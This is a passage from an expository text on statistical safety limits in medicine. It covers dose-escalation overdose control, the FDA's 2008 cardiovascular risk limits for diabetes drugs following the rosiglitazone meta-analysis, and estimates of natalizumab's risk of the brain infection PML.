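The rule can stop a trial from reaching a useful dose. *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control* (Zhang, Chiang and Wang, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which four groups of three patients receive 10, 25, 50 and 100 milligrams of a drug, respectively, and none of the 12 patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. The model gives a 78% probability that 100 milligrams is too low. But the rule does not allow 200 milligrams, because the model gives a 29% probability that this dose is too toxic.

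Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the later design's rule, which only caps the probability of overdosing. The 1998 method also counts underdosing as a loss, though a smaller one. One of their remedies gives overdosing three times the weight of underdosing and raises the dose by one step if the weighted probability of underdosing at the current dose is still higher. At 100 milligrams, the probability of underdosing is 77.7% and that of overdosing is 3.7%. The weighted values are 0.25 × 0.777 = 0.19 and 0.75 × 0.037 = 0.03, so the next patients would receive 200 milligrams.

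In *Optimization of EWOC principle in BLRM design for phase 1 oncology trials*, Guo, Kent and colleagues (2024) proposed the simpler change of raising the cutoff from 0.25 to between 0.3 and 0.4. Even a cutoff of 0.3 would permit 200 milligrams in the example above. In their simulations, the higher cutoff made the design more likely to find the right dose with little additional overdosing, and the design then performed about as well as its competitors. With a higher cutoff, researchers keep the same target rate of dose-limiting toxicity but accept a greater chance of exceeding it in return for a smaller chance of stopping at too low a dose. A cutoff of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 40% of patients will have a dose-limiting toxicity.

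A low dose can also deprive patients in the trial of a benefit. Rogatko and colleagues cite a review of 460 phase I trials from 1991 to 2002, in which 10.6% of the patients assessed for a response to treatment had one. Future patients can lose more, because a dose that is too low may make a useful drug look ineffective in later trials.

### The naptumomab estafenatox trial

Overdose control can also fail when the model omits a trait that affects a patient's risk. Naptumomab estafenatox, an experimental drug, attaches to tumor cells and directs the patient's immune system against them. Doctors had to adjust the dose of its predecessors to each patient's antibodies against part of the drug, so the researchers included antibody levels in the dosing model. They designed the trial for lung cancer and later opened it to patients with pancreatic and kidney cancer, but did not add cancer type to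 the model. The target rate was 20%, and the cutoff rose from 0.25 to 0.5 during the trial.

Overall, 15% of the patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, which is below the target. Tighiouart and Rogatko then analyzed the results by cancer type, and Borghaei, Alpaugh and colleagues (2009), in *Phase I dose escalation, pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic study of naptumomab estafenatox*, reported a separate maximum tolerated dose for each group:

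| Cancer type | Patients | Dose-limiting toxicities | Rate | Maximum tolerated dose (micrograms per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 11 | 4 | 36% | 15 |
| Lung or pancreatic | 28 | 2 | 7% | 26 |
| All | 39 | 6 | 15% | – |

Tighiouart and Rogatko concluded that the trial had overdosed the kidney patients and underdosed the others. The evidence for this is suggestive at best because there were so few patients. If cancer type made no difference and the groups received similar doses, at least four of the six toxicities would fall among the kidney patients about 4% of the time, but the 95% interval for the effect of cancer type in Tighiouart and Rogatko's model includes zero. Some biological support comes from Eisen, Hedlund and colleagues (2014), who report in *Naptumomab Estafenatox* that kidney patients had a stronger immune reaction to the drug, as measured by the signaling protein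 interleukin-2.

Including cancer type from the start would probably have had little downside. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe earlier simulations with two groups of patients. When the groups tolerated different doses, a design that ignored the difference gave more patients an overdose, and running a separate trial for each group made the estimates less precise. When both groups tolerated the same dose, accounting for the groups barely worsened the results.

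The investigators set the doses for later trials by cancer type. Eisen and colleagues report recommended doses of 15 micrograms per kilogram for kidney cancer and 22 for lung and pancreatic cancer. A regulator can exclude a high-risk subgroup when it approves a drug, but here the kidney patients stayed in the program at a lower dose. A later trial gave about half of 513 kidney cancer patients the kidney dose of naptumomab with the immune drug interferon alfa, and gave the rest interferon alone. *A Randomized Phase 2/3 Study of Naptumomab Estafenatox + IFN-α vs IFN-α* reports that adding naptumomab did not prolong life, with median survival of 17.1 months with it and 17.5 without it.

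The larger trial also changed the researchers' view of the antibodies. In phase I, most patients had low levels, which did not appear to affect how much of the drug reached the bloodstream at relevant doses. The larger trial recruited in different countries, and in some of them patients had higher levels, which predicted too little exposure to the drug. Eisen and colleagues now consider antibody levels important for selecting patients.

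## Diabetes drugs and the limit on heart risk

Doctors in cancer trials can usually recognize a dose-limiting toxicity within weeks. Heart attacks caused by a diabetes drug are much harder to detect, because many people with type 2 diabetes have heart attacks anyway and nobody can tell which ones the drug caused. The harm shows up only as a higher rate of heart attacks in a large group. In 2008, after a widely used drug came under suspicion, the FDA set a numerical limit on this kind of harm for new diabetes drugs.

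### Rosiglitazone

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and makes too little of it. In 1999, the FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, because it lowered blood sugar. Lower blood sugar reliably reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes, but its effect on heart attacks and strokes had proved unpredictable. The drug's first trials were too small to measure its effect on heart attacks and strokes, even though cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes.

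In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) combined the results of many small trials in a meta-analysis. Of the 48 suitable trials lasting more than 24 weeks, six had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, which left 42 trials with 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on other treatments or placebo. The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98. For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so the best estimate was a 43% increase in risk, but the data were compatible with anything from 3% to 98%. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74.

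The rosiglitazone groups had 86 heart attacks and the comparison groups had 72, but the rate was slightly lower with rosiglitazone (5.5 per 1,000 patients against 5.9). These pooled figures are misleading because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. In one large trial, twice as many patients took the comparison drugs as took rosiglitazone. If such a trial has many heart attacks, it raises the overall rate for the comparison groups even if rosiglitazone did worse within the trial.

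Nissen and Wolski therefore used the Peto method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial. For each trial, it calculates how many of the heart attacks would fall in the rosiglitazone group, on average, if the drug made no difference. It then combines the gaps between the observed and expected numbers:

ln(odds ratio) = sum of (observed − expected) / sum of variances

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each variance measures how much the observed number would vary by chance alone. The published interval implies that the variances add up to about 36 and the gaps to about 13. The rosiglitazone groups had 86 heart attacks, compared with about 73 expected if the drug had no effect. An excess of 12 would have just reached statistical significance, so a few different diagnoses could have changed the conclusion.

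Nissen and Wolski acknowledged this weakness and others. They had only published summaries, not patient records. The companies had not designed the trials to study heart disease, and most trials had no central committee to check the diagnoses. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that when others reanalyzed the data with different statistical corrections, the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, of which 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had events in only one group. In about two thirds of the trials, a larger share of comparison patients than rosiglitazone patients dropped out, which may have left more time to record events in the rosiglitazone group.

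In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to a higher heart risk (*Thiazolidinediones*), but voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market. One speaker at that meeting, who argued that the meta-analysis was too poor to be given any weight, later wrote a history of the affair (Turner, 2020, in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*).

### The RECORD trial

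A large trial of rosiglitazone and heart disease, called RECORD, was already under way because the European regulator had requested it in 2000. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone plus one older diabetes drug or to two older drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the results after an average of 5.5 years as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events occur over time:

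| Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death or hospital admission | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |
| Heart attack | 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.63 |

The first result is reassuring about cardiovascular harm overall, but the second is inconclusive because its interval includes both no increase and the 43% increase from the meta-analysis. Patients on rosiglitazone also took more statins, as *PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* points out, and these may have prevented some heart attacks. The trial did find more heart failure with rosiglitazone, a known side effect of this class of drugs.

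European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market, but the FDA kept it on sale from 2010 under strict prescribing limits. The Duke Clinical Research Institute then re-examined RECORD's data at the FDA's request and confirmed the original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports. The FDA lifted the prescribing limits in 2013 and ended the remaining special safety program in 2015.

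Turner argues that by then the FDA evidently no longer believed the 2007 result. That is a fair reading of the agency's actions, but RECORD did not prove the result wrong. The re-examination could show whether the investigators had classified events correctly, but it could not make up for the small number of heart attacks in the trial.

### The 2008 limits

By 2008, concern extended beyond rosiglitazone. In trials of muraglitazar, a related drug that never reached the market, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. In another trial, 257 patients died under intensive blood sugar control and 203 under standard control. The FDA (2018) cites both examples in a review of the rule's history. At a meeting in July 2008, most of its advisers thought that trials of a drug should have to rule out a hazard ratio above a limit between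 1.2 and 1.4.

The agency published its rule that December, in the guidance FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). An independent committee, unaware of which treatment each patient received, was to check all cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Companies usually combined the three into a single outcome, the composite, which counts the first of these events that a patient has. They then had to estimate the ratio of the risk with the drug to the risk without it. What followed depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for that ratio:

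| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data before it applies for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company generally has to show in a later trial that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a later heart trial |

This rule has the same form as a Seldonian safety test. The measure of harm is g = risk ratio − limit, and the drug passes if an upper confidence bound on g is below zero. Only the upper end of the 95% interval matters, so the permitted error rate, δ, is 2.5%. A drug that really raises the risk by 30% would pass the 1.3 limit in about one trial in 40.

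The insulin algorithm did not allow any increase in average harm, whereas the FDA allowed up to 30%. If the FDA had set the limit at 1.0, a drug with no effect on heart risk would pass only 2.5% of the time, however large the trial, because the upper end of the interval would almost always be above 1. The insulin algorithm could use the stricter limit because it searched for policies that reduce harm.

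The FDA warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval were below the limit of 1.8. With an upper end just below 1.8, the interval would start at about 1.25, so the drug would almost certainly be harmful.

### How many events the limits require

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of events, which is why a trial of thousands of healthy people may reveal little about heart risk. Suppose that two groups of equal size have d events in total, about d/2 in each. The variance of the logarithm of the estimated ratio is then about 2/d + 2/d = 4/d, so its standard error is 2/√d. The upper end of the 95% interval follows from

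ln(upper end) = ln(estimated ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√d

If the drug has no effect, the true ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The estimate may still come out above 1 by chance, but in 90% of trials its logarithm will be less than 1.28 × 2/√d. For the drug to pass in all of those trials, the company needs

(1.28 + 1.96) × 2/√d ≤ ln(limit)

Solving for the number of events gives

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)²

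Without rounding the multipliers, this comes to 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. Companies planned their trials around these numbers. Novo Nordisk's SUSTAIN-6 trial of semaglutide had to exclude a ratio of 1.8 before approval, so it was to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. The planners of TECOS, a trial of sitagliptin, expected about 611 events, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

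If 3% of patients have an event each year, recording 611 events requires about 20,000 patient-years of follow-up, such as 10,000 people for two years. If only 0.5% do, recording them requires more than 120,000. Companies therefore had a strong reason to recruit older patients and people with heart disease, as the FDA had recommended. The agency also pointed out that such patients would use the drugs after approval.

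The requirement went far beyond earlier practice. The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original trials of saxagliptin, 38 in those of liraglutide and 18 in those of alogliptin. If the groups were the same size and had the same event rate, 40 events would put the upper end of the interval at about 1.86, and 18 would put it at about 2.5. The later heart trials of these drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events, respectively.

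A drug can also pass the 1.3 limit while causing some harm. With 611 events, it passes if the estimated ratio is below about 1.11. A drug with a true ratio of 1.2 passes in about one trial in six. The limit permits a 20% increase, so such a pass is not an error, but it does not mean that the drug leaves heart risk unchanged.

### From a ratio to extra events

How many people a ratio of 1.3 would harm depends on how many would have had an event without the drug:

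extra events = (ratio − 1) × baseline rate

*Time-dependent event accumulation in a cardiovascular outcome trial* reports that baseline rates in the placebo groups of heart trials of diabetes drugs ranged from 24.2 per 1,000 patient-years in a trial of dapagliflozin to 58.7 in the Harmony Outcomes trial. The table also includes a hypothetical group at lower risk, such as younger patients without heart disease.

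| Patients | Baseline events per 1,000 per year | Extra events at a ratio of 1.3 | Extra events at a ratio of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk (hypothetical) | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Dapagliflozin trial | 24.2 | 7.3 | 19.4 |
| Harmony Outcomes | 58.7 | 17.6 | 47.0 |

At the 1.3 limit, the drug would cause one extra event a year for every 57 patients like those in Harmony Outcomes, but only one for every 667 of the lower-risk patients. Two patients who read that a drug raises heart risk by at most 30% may therefore face very different dangers. In the rosiglitazone trials, about 6 in 1,000 comparison patients had a heart attack, so a 43% increase would mean two or three more per 1,000.

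These calculations assume that the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, but the limit applies only to the average. Suppose a tenth of baseline events occur in patients with a certain trait, and the drug quadruples their risk but has no effect on anyone else. The overall ratio is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. The FDA asked companies to look for differences by age, sex and race where possible, but set no separate limit for any subgroup.

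### What the required trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed heart trials for eight drugs under the rule. Most of the trials compared the drug with a placebo, and patients in both groups continued their usual care. Doctors could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs, which helped keep blood sugar similar in the two groups. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* explains that researchers wanted to measure the drug's effect separately from the effect of lower blood sugar.

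None of the eight trials found an increase in the main composite outcome. Neither did TECOS, the sitagliptin trial, which the FDA did not count among the eight. Its hazard ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.09, well below the limit of 1.3.

Some drugs unexpectedly reduced heart risk. In 2015, the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial found fewer cardiovascular events with empagliflozin, mainly because fewer patients died of cardiovascular causes. The following year, the FDA approved the drug for reducing such deaths in people with type 2 diabetes and heart disease, the first approval of its kind for a diabetes drug. Trials of liraglutide and semaglutide also found benefits. Companies ran these trials to rule out harm, but a trial with hundreds of events can also detect a moderate benefit.

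The parts of a composite can move in different directions. In the empagliflozin trial, nonfatal heart attacks did not fall much, and the FDA saw a possible increase in nonfatal strokes. The composite counts a nonfatal stroke the same as a death, so a fall in deaths can offset a rise in strokes.

### Heart failure and other harms outside the composite

In SAVOR-TIMI 53, which followed 16,492 patients for a median of 2.1 years, saxagliptin met the limit for the composite, but more patients who took it were hospitalized for heart failure. The increase was nominally significant, meaning that it passed the usual statistical threshold without a correction for the many outcomes examined. Heart failure was not part of the composite, so even a large increase could have left the main result unchanged.

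The FDA had reason to expect this kind of harm. Rosiglitazone's class of drugs was already known to cause heart failure, and 13 patients on muraglitazar had developed it, versus one in the comparison groups. The 2008 guidance allowed companies to add other events to the composite but did not mention heart failure.

Related drugs may share the problem, but the evidence is mixed. The trial of alogliptin, which works in the same way as saxagliptin, found an increase in heart failure of similar size, but it was not statistically significant. That trial was shorter, and the FDA could not tell whether longer follow-up would have confirmed the increase. TECOS found no such increase with sitagliptin, another drug of this type.

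A second committee later re-examined the heart failure cases in TECOS. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* reports that the two committees agreed on 825 of 998 cases, or 83%. The second rejected 102 cases that the first had accepted, and accepted 71 that the first had rejected. The comparison between sitagliptin and placebo hardly changed, which suggests that the disagreements did not favor either group. But the disagreements show that trained experts can differ about whether a harm occurred.

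Canagliflozin's trials found fewer cardiovascular events but more amputations, another harm outside the composite. A safety test limits only the harm its designers choose to measure. Researchers noticed the heart failure and the amputations because they recorded these outcomes separately, in trials large enough to show a difference.

### For and against the rule

The rule's main achievement was better evidence. Before 2008, reviewers had to rely on a few events that investigators reported in short trials of relatively healthy patients. Liraglutide's original trials excluded people with significant cardiovascular disease. The larger trials gave millions of patients evidence that their drugs did not increase the composite outcome, and showed that some drugs protect the heart.

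Critics mainly objected that every new diabetes drug needed the same expensive evidence, even if nothing in its earlier trials suggested a heart risk. Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Endpoints, CV Requirements Get Special Handling At FDA-Patient Meeting* reported that diabetes advocates asked the FDA to relax the pre-approval requirements. Critics could also point out that the rule arose from a disputed meta-analysis and that no drug had failed.

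The absence of failures is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. Even if the eight drugs were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, eight passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the same calculation as for a trial without injuries. The drugs also came from only three classes, and companies may have dropped riskier drugs early because they knew a heart trial was coming. On the other hand, the benefits found in the trials do not justify a safety limit by themselves, since the FDA could have encouraged large trials in other ways.

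In October 2018, the FDA's advisers urged it to abandon the two-step system. According to Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs*, they thought longer pre-approval trials with more varied patients could replace separate heart trials. They also wanted heart safety data to cover more than heart attacks and strokes, and they wanted the FDA to require trials after approval only when earlier results gave cause for concern.

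### The 2020 draft

In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 rule and published a draft replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft sets no general limit on the risk ratio. Instead, it specifies how much evidence companies should collect in their main trials before approval:

| Evidence | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total exposure to the drug | 4,000 patient-years |
| Patients exposed for at least one year | 1,500 |
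| Patients exposed for at least two years | 500 |
| Patients with moderate or severe kidney disease | 500 |
| Patients with cardiovascular disease | 600 |
| Patients over 65 | 600 |

A patient may count toward more than one of the last three groups, but together the groups should include at least 1,200 different patients. Experts still have to check cardiovascular events, and the FDA may still ask a company to rule out a particular degree of risk if a concern arises.

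The new approach covers a wider range of patients and harms but gives a weaker guarantee about the composite. Suppose the drug group and the comparison group each have 4,000 patient-years and 10 events per 1,000 patient-years, or about 80 events in total. By the formula above, 80 events are usually enough to exclude a doubling of the risk but far too few to exclude a 30% increase. A company could meet every minimum in the table without showing that its drug stays within any stated limit.

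The replacement is still not final, more than six years after the FDA dropped the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. In May 2026 the agency's website listed it as a draft, not for implementation, and FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the new and revised drafts planned for the year, does not include a new version.

The FDA still demands heart trials for some drugs. When it approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron in April 2026, it required the company to finish a trial in patients with type 2 diabetes and a raised heart risk, and to report on cardiovascular events and liver injury (Fierce Pharma's *FDA tells Eli Lilly to round up more safety info*). Later that month, Lilly announced that the pill had done no worse than insulin glargine on a composite of cardiovascular events (BioPharm International, 2026).

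Companies also have a commercial reason to run such trials, because proof of a heart benefit can lead to a new approved use. In August 2026, the FDA approved Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) for reducing heart risk in people with type 2 diabetes, based on a trial with 13,299 participants. Smith (2026), in *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*, reports a hazard ratio of 0.92, which showed that Mounjaro was no worse than dulaglutide but not that it was better. That was enough because dulaglutide was already known to protect the heart. If the comparison had been a placebo, the same conclusion would have shown only that Mounjaro did not raise heart risk by more than the permitted margin.

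## Natalizumab and a rare fatal brain infection

Some harms, unlike heart attacks in people with diabetes, almost never occur without the drug that causes them. A few cases of such a harm are enough to identify the cause, but a trial of ordinary size may not contain any. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, caused a rare, fatal brain infection of this kind. The FDA let the drug return to the market knowing that it would kill some patients.

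### Approval, withdrawal and return

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibers in the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have relapses, in which symptoms such as numbness or loss of vision flare up, and many become disabled over time. Natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, is an antibody that keeps immune cells from entering the brain. Patients usually receive it by infusion every four weeks.

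The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, one year into two trials planned to last two years. It used accelerated approval, which makes a drug for a serious disease available on preliminary evidence while the company continues its trials. Relapses were 66% lower than with placebo in one trial and 54% lower in the other, where every patient also took an older drug, interferon beta-1a. *FDA and the Media* points out that the agency had required two years of relapse data for all earlier multiple sclerosis drugs, and that nobody yet knew whether natalizumab slowed disability.

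Biogen took the drug off the market in February 2005, after two patients in the second trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) and one of them died. In PML, the JC virus, which at least half of adults carry without symptoms, multiplies in the brain and destroys the insulation of nerve fibers. A healthy immune system prevents this. No known treatment reliably stops PML, and it usually leads to death or severe disability.

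The FDA's reviewers had looked for harms related to the immune system before approval and found no PML. A later search of trial records revealed a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease. He had died in 2003, almost a year before the approval, but his doctors had mistaken the PML for a brain tumor. A trial can therefore miss a rare harm that occurs in one of its patients, because nobody expects that harm.

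Two cases were enough to stop sales because PML typically occurs only in people with weakened immune systems. In the rosiglitazone trials, by contrast, 158 heart attacks were not enough to establish whether the drug was responsible. About a year after the withdrawal, the FDA's advisers voted to bring natalizumab back, and in June 2006 the agency agreed. It required a restricted distribution program and approved the drug for use on its own, mainly for patients who had not improved enough on other treatments or could not tolerate them.

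### The rule of three

When none of n patients in a trial suffers a certain harm, the 95% upper bound on its true risk, p, is the value that would make such a result 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,500 patients, it again gives a bound of 2 in 1,000.

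That number of patients is typical. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends giving such a drug to about 1,500 people in total before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular reaction, the bound on its one-year risk is 3%. A harm that takes more than a year to develop may not show up.

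By the same rule, researchers need about 30,000 patients on a drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000. By 2009, only 37,284 people in the United States had received natalizumab, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri Presented at CMSC* (2024).

For a personalized insulin policy, n is the number of days. If a patient goes a year without a dangerous day, and the days are independent, the bound is 3/365, which still allows about three dangerous days a year.

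Regulators often learn of serious harms after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) or issued a safety communication, or the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons. Only three drugs were withdrawn. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were more frequent among biologics (drugs made from living cells) and among drugs with accelerated approval, and natalizumab belonged to both groups.

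The 32% does not measure how often approval was a mistake. A drug's benefits may still outweigh the harm described in a new warning, and some harms never lead to a warning because nobody connects them to the drug.

### A trial of 70,000 infants

Researchers can plan a large enough trial if they know which harm to look for. In 1999, the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against the diarrhea-causing rotavirus, withdrew it from the US market about a year after approval. The vaccine had caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one section of the bowel slides into the next, in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. Before approval, five cases had occurred among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

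Merck therefore tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. It needed the placebo group because some infants have this obstruction without any vaccine. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari et al., 2006) reported six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of any dose. No vaccinated infant had an obstruction within 42 days of the first dose, the period when RotaShield had been most dangerous. With about 34,000 vaccinated infants, the rule of three puts the risk in that period below about 0.9 in 10,000.

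The trial narrowly ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's. After approval, monitoring of far more infants revealed a small risk from rotavirus vaccines, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20,000. To exclude a risk of 1 in 100,000, the trial would have needed about 300,000 vaccinated infants with no cases.

### The first estimate for PML

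*Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Yousry et al., 2006) describes how specialists checked 3,116 former trial participants for PML before natalizumab returned to the market. The participants had taken the drug for about 18 months on average. The specialists confirmed the three known cases and found no others, so the estimated risk was about 1 in 1,000.

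For three observed cases, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both numbers by 3,116 gives an interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. Biogen presented this estimate to the FDA's advisers in 2006. The agency's press release on the drug's return did not include the estimate, and *FDA and the Media* found that 11 of 14 stories in major newspapers also left it out.

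Later estimates fell both below and above the interval. In 2009, Biogen's head of drug safety told a conference that the risk was closer to 0.12 per 1,000, according to Practical Neurology. By June 2015, doctors worldwide had confirmed 566 cases, and *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives a global risk of 3.96 per 1,000, with an interval from 3.64 to 4.30.

The main reason was probably the length of treatment. The first interval allowed for chance among trial patients treated for about 18 months. It was reasonable for them, but doctors could not apply it to people who would take the drug for much longer. In early 2009, nobody who had started after the drug's return had taken it for three years, and many had only just begun. As patients stayed on the drug, more of them reached the years in which PML is most common.

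Natalizumab carries a risk of PML even when taken alone, so the early belief that it was safer that way was too optimistic. Both trial patients with multiple sclerosis who developed PML had also been taking interferon, but in 2008 doctors reported two cases in patients who took only natalizumab. The FDA still thought that the risk might be lower without other immune drugs.

### Three traits and a hundredfold difference

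By February 2012, PML had developed in 212 of 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012) broke this average down by three traits: whether patients had antibodies to the JC virus, whether they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and whether they had been on natalizumab for more than two years. The researchers all worked for Biogen, as MDedge noted, but the company also held much of the relevant data.

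Blood samples from before the diagnosis were available for 54 of the patients with PML, and all 54 had antibodies. By the rule of three, at most about 5.6% of PML patients would test negative beforehand. The risk for people without antibodies then follows from

risk if negative = overall risk × share of PML patients who are negative / share of all patients who are negative

About 45% of people with multiple sclerosis test negative for the antibodies. If one of the 54 PML patients had been negative, the risk for this group would be 2.13 × (1/54) / 0.45, or about 0.09 per 1,000. The published estimate is 0.09 or less, with an interval from 0 to 0.48. For patients who had antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants and were in their third or fourth year of treatment, the estimate is 11.1 per 1,000, with an interval from 8.3 to 14.5. The best estimates differ by a factor of more than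 100, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the lower estimate is so uncertain.

Robert Fox, a neurologist who was not involved in the study, told Practical Neurology (2012) that natalizumab is "a different drug for different patients". The overall rate of 2.1 per 1,000 was correct but described neither group well.

Researchers later found that the risk of PML also depends on the amount of antibody, which a laboratory test reports as an index. Biogen's *Tysabri (Natalizumab) Healthcare Professional Guide* (2026), which Malta's regulator approved in May 2026, gives the following estimates of PML cases per 1,000 antibody-positive patients in each year of treatment. The first four columns of estimates are for patients who never took immunosuppressants.

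| Year of treatment | Index unknown | Index up to 0.9 | Index 0.9 to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 | Earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

For antibody-negative patients, the guide gives a single estimate of 0.1 per 1,000. The figures in the table are yearly, so a patient's total risk is roughly the sum of the figures for each year of treatment. After six years on the drug, a patient who never took immunosuppressants has a total risk of about 29 per 1,000 (1 in 34) if their index is above 1.5, and about 2 per 1,000 if it is 0.9 or less.

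The first row shows why one-year trial results gave so little warning. If 1,500 antibody-positive patients with no earlier immunosuppressants took the drug for a year, the expected number of PML cases would be 0.15, so there would probably be none. If they all continued for four years, about ten would develop it. Enrolling twice as many patients for one year would have helped much less than following the original patients for longer.

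The estimates also depend on the data used. The European figures come from 21,696 participants in four studies and account for when each patient stopped treatment. For patients with antibodies and no earlier immunosuppressants, they add up to 6 per 1,000 over the third and fourth years. The US label, Biogen's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives 2 per 1,000 for the same group and period, based on about 100,000 US patients. Both tables rank the groups similarly, but a patient could reasonably be told either number.

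Patients can also move between groups. According to the US label, 3% to 8% of patients change from negative to positive each year, and the test misses about 3% of those with antibodies. Doctors therefore need to repeat the test. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) describes a study of a newer test, introduced with a near-copy of the drug called Tyruko. The newer test agreed with Biogen's in 85.5% of cases and tended to place patients in higher risk groups, so a patient's estimated risk may change because the laboratory uses a different test.

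### Restricted use

In the United States, patients can get natalizumab only through a restricted program, such as Biogen's TOUCH. The FDA can require such a program, known as a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, when it considers a drug too dangerous for ordinary prescribing.

Under TOUCH, doctors must be certified and must explain the risks and benefits to each patient. Patients must enroll and sign a form stating that they understand the risks. Only certified pharmacies and infusion centers may supply the drug. The doctor examines the patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that, and also decides every six months whether to authorize another six months of treatment. The checks continue for at least six months after the last dose, because PML can appear after a patient stops treatment. Doctors must also report PML cases, deaths and hospital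 admissions for certain infections to Biogen.

Doctors look for symptoms such as clumsiness on one side of the body, changes in vision or confusion, and stop the drug at the first sign. The infection is hard to recognize because multiple sclerosis can cause similar symptoms. The European guide recommends a brain scan at least once a year, and suggests one every three to six months for patients at high risk. The US program does not require antibody testing, although its six-monthly form includes a question about the result. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab raised a similar question about testing patients for a gene variant.

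The program is still in force, including for Tyruko. FDA's *Supplement Approval* letter of July 2026 requires Tyruko's maker, Sandoz, to submit an assessment of its program every October. The agency changed the timetable to make it easier to report PML rates accurately across all natalizumab products.

### Evidence on the program's effect

The program clearly helped the FDA count cases. It recorded who took the drug in the United States, so the agency could calculate a risk instead of relying on scattered reports of cases among an unknown number of patients. It is much less clear whether the program also prevents PML. Katz's *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation from the FDA's neurology division, credited it with providing incidence data in real time but ended by asking, "Does it really help?"

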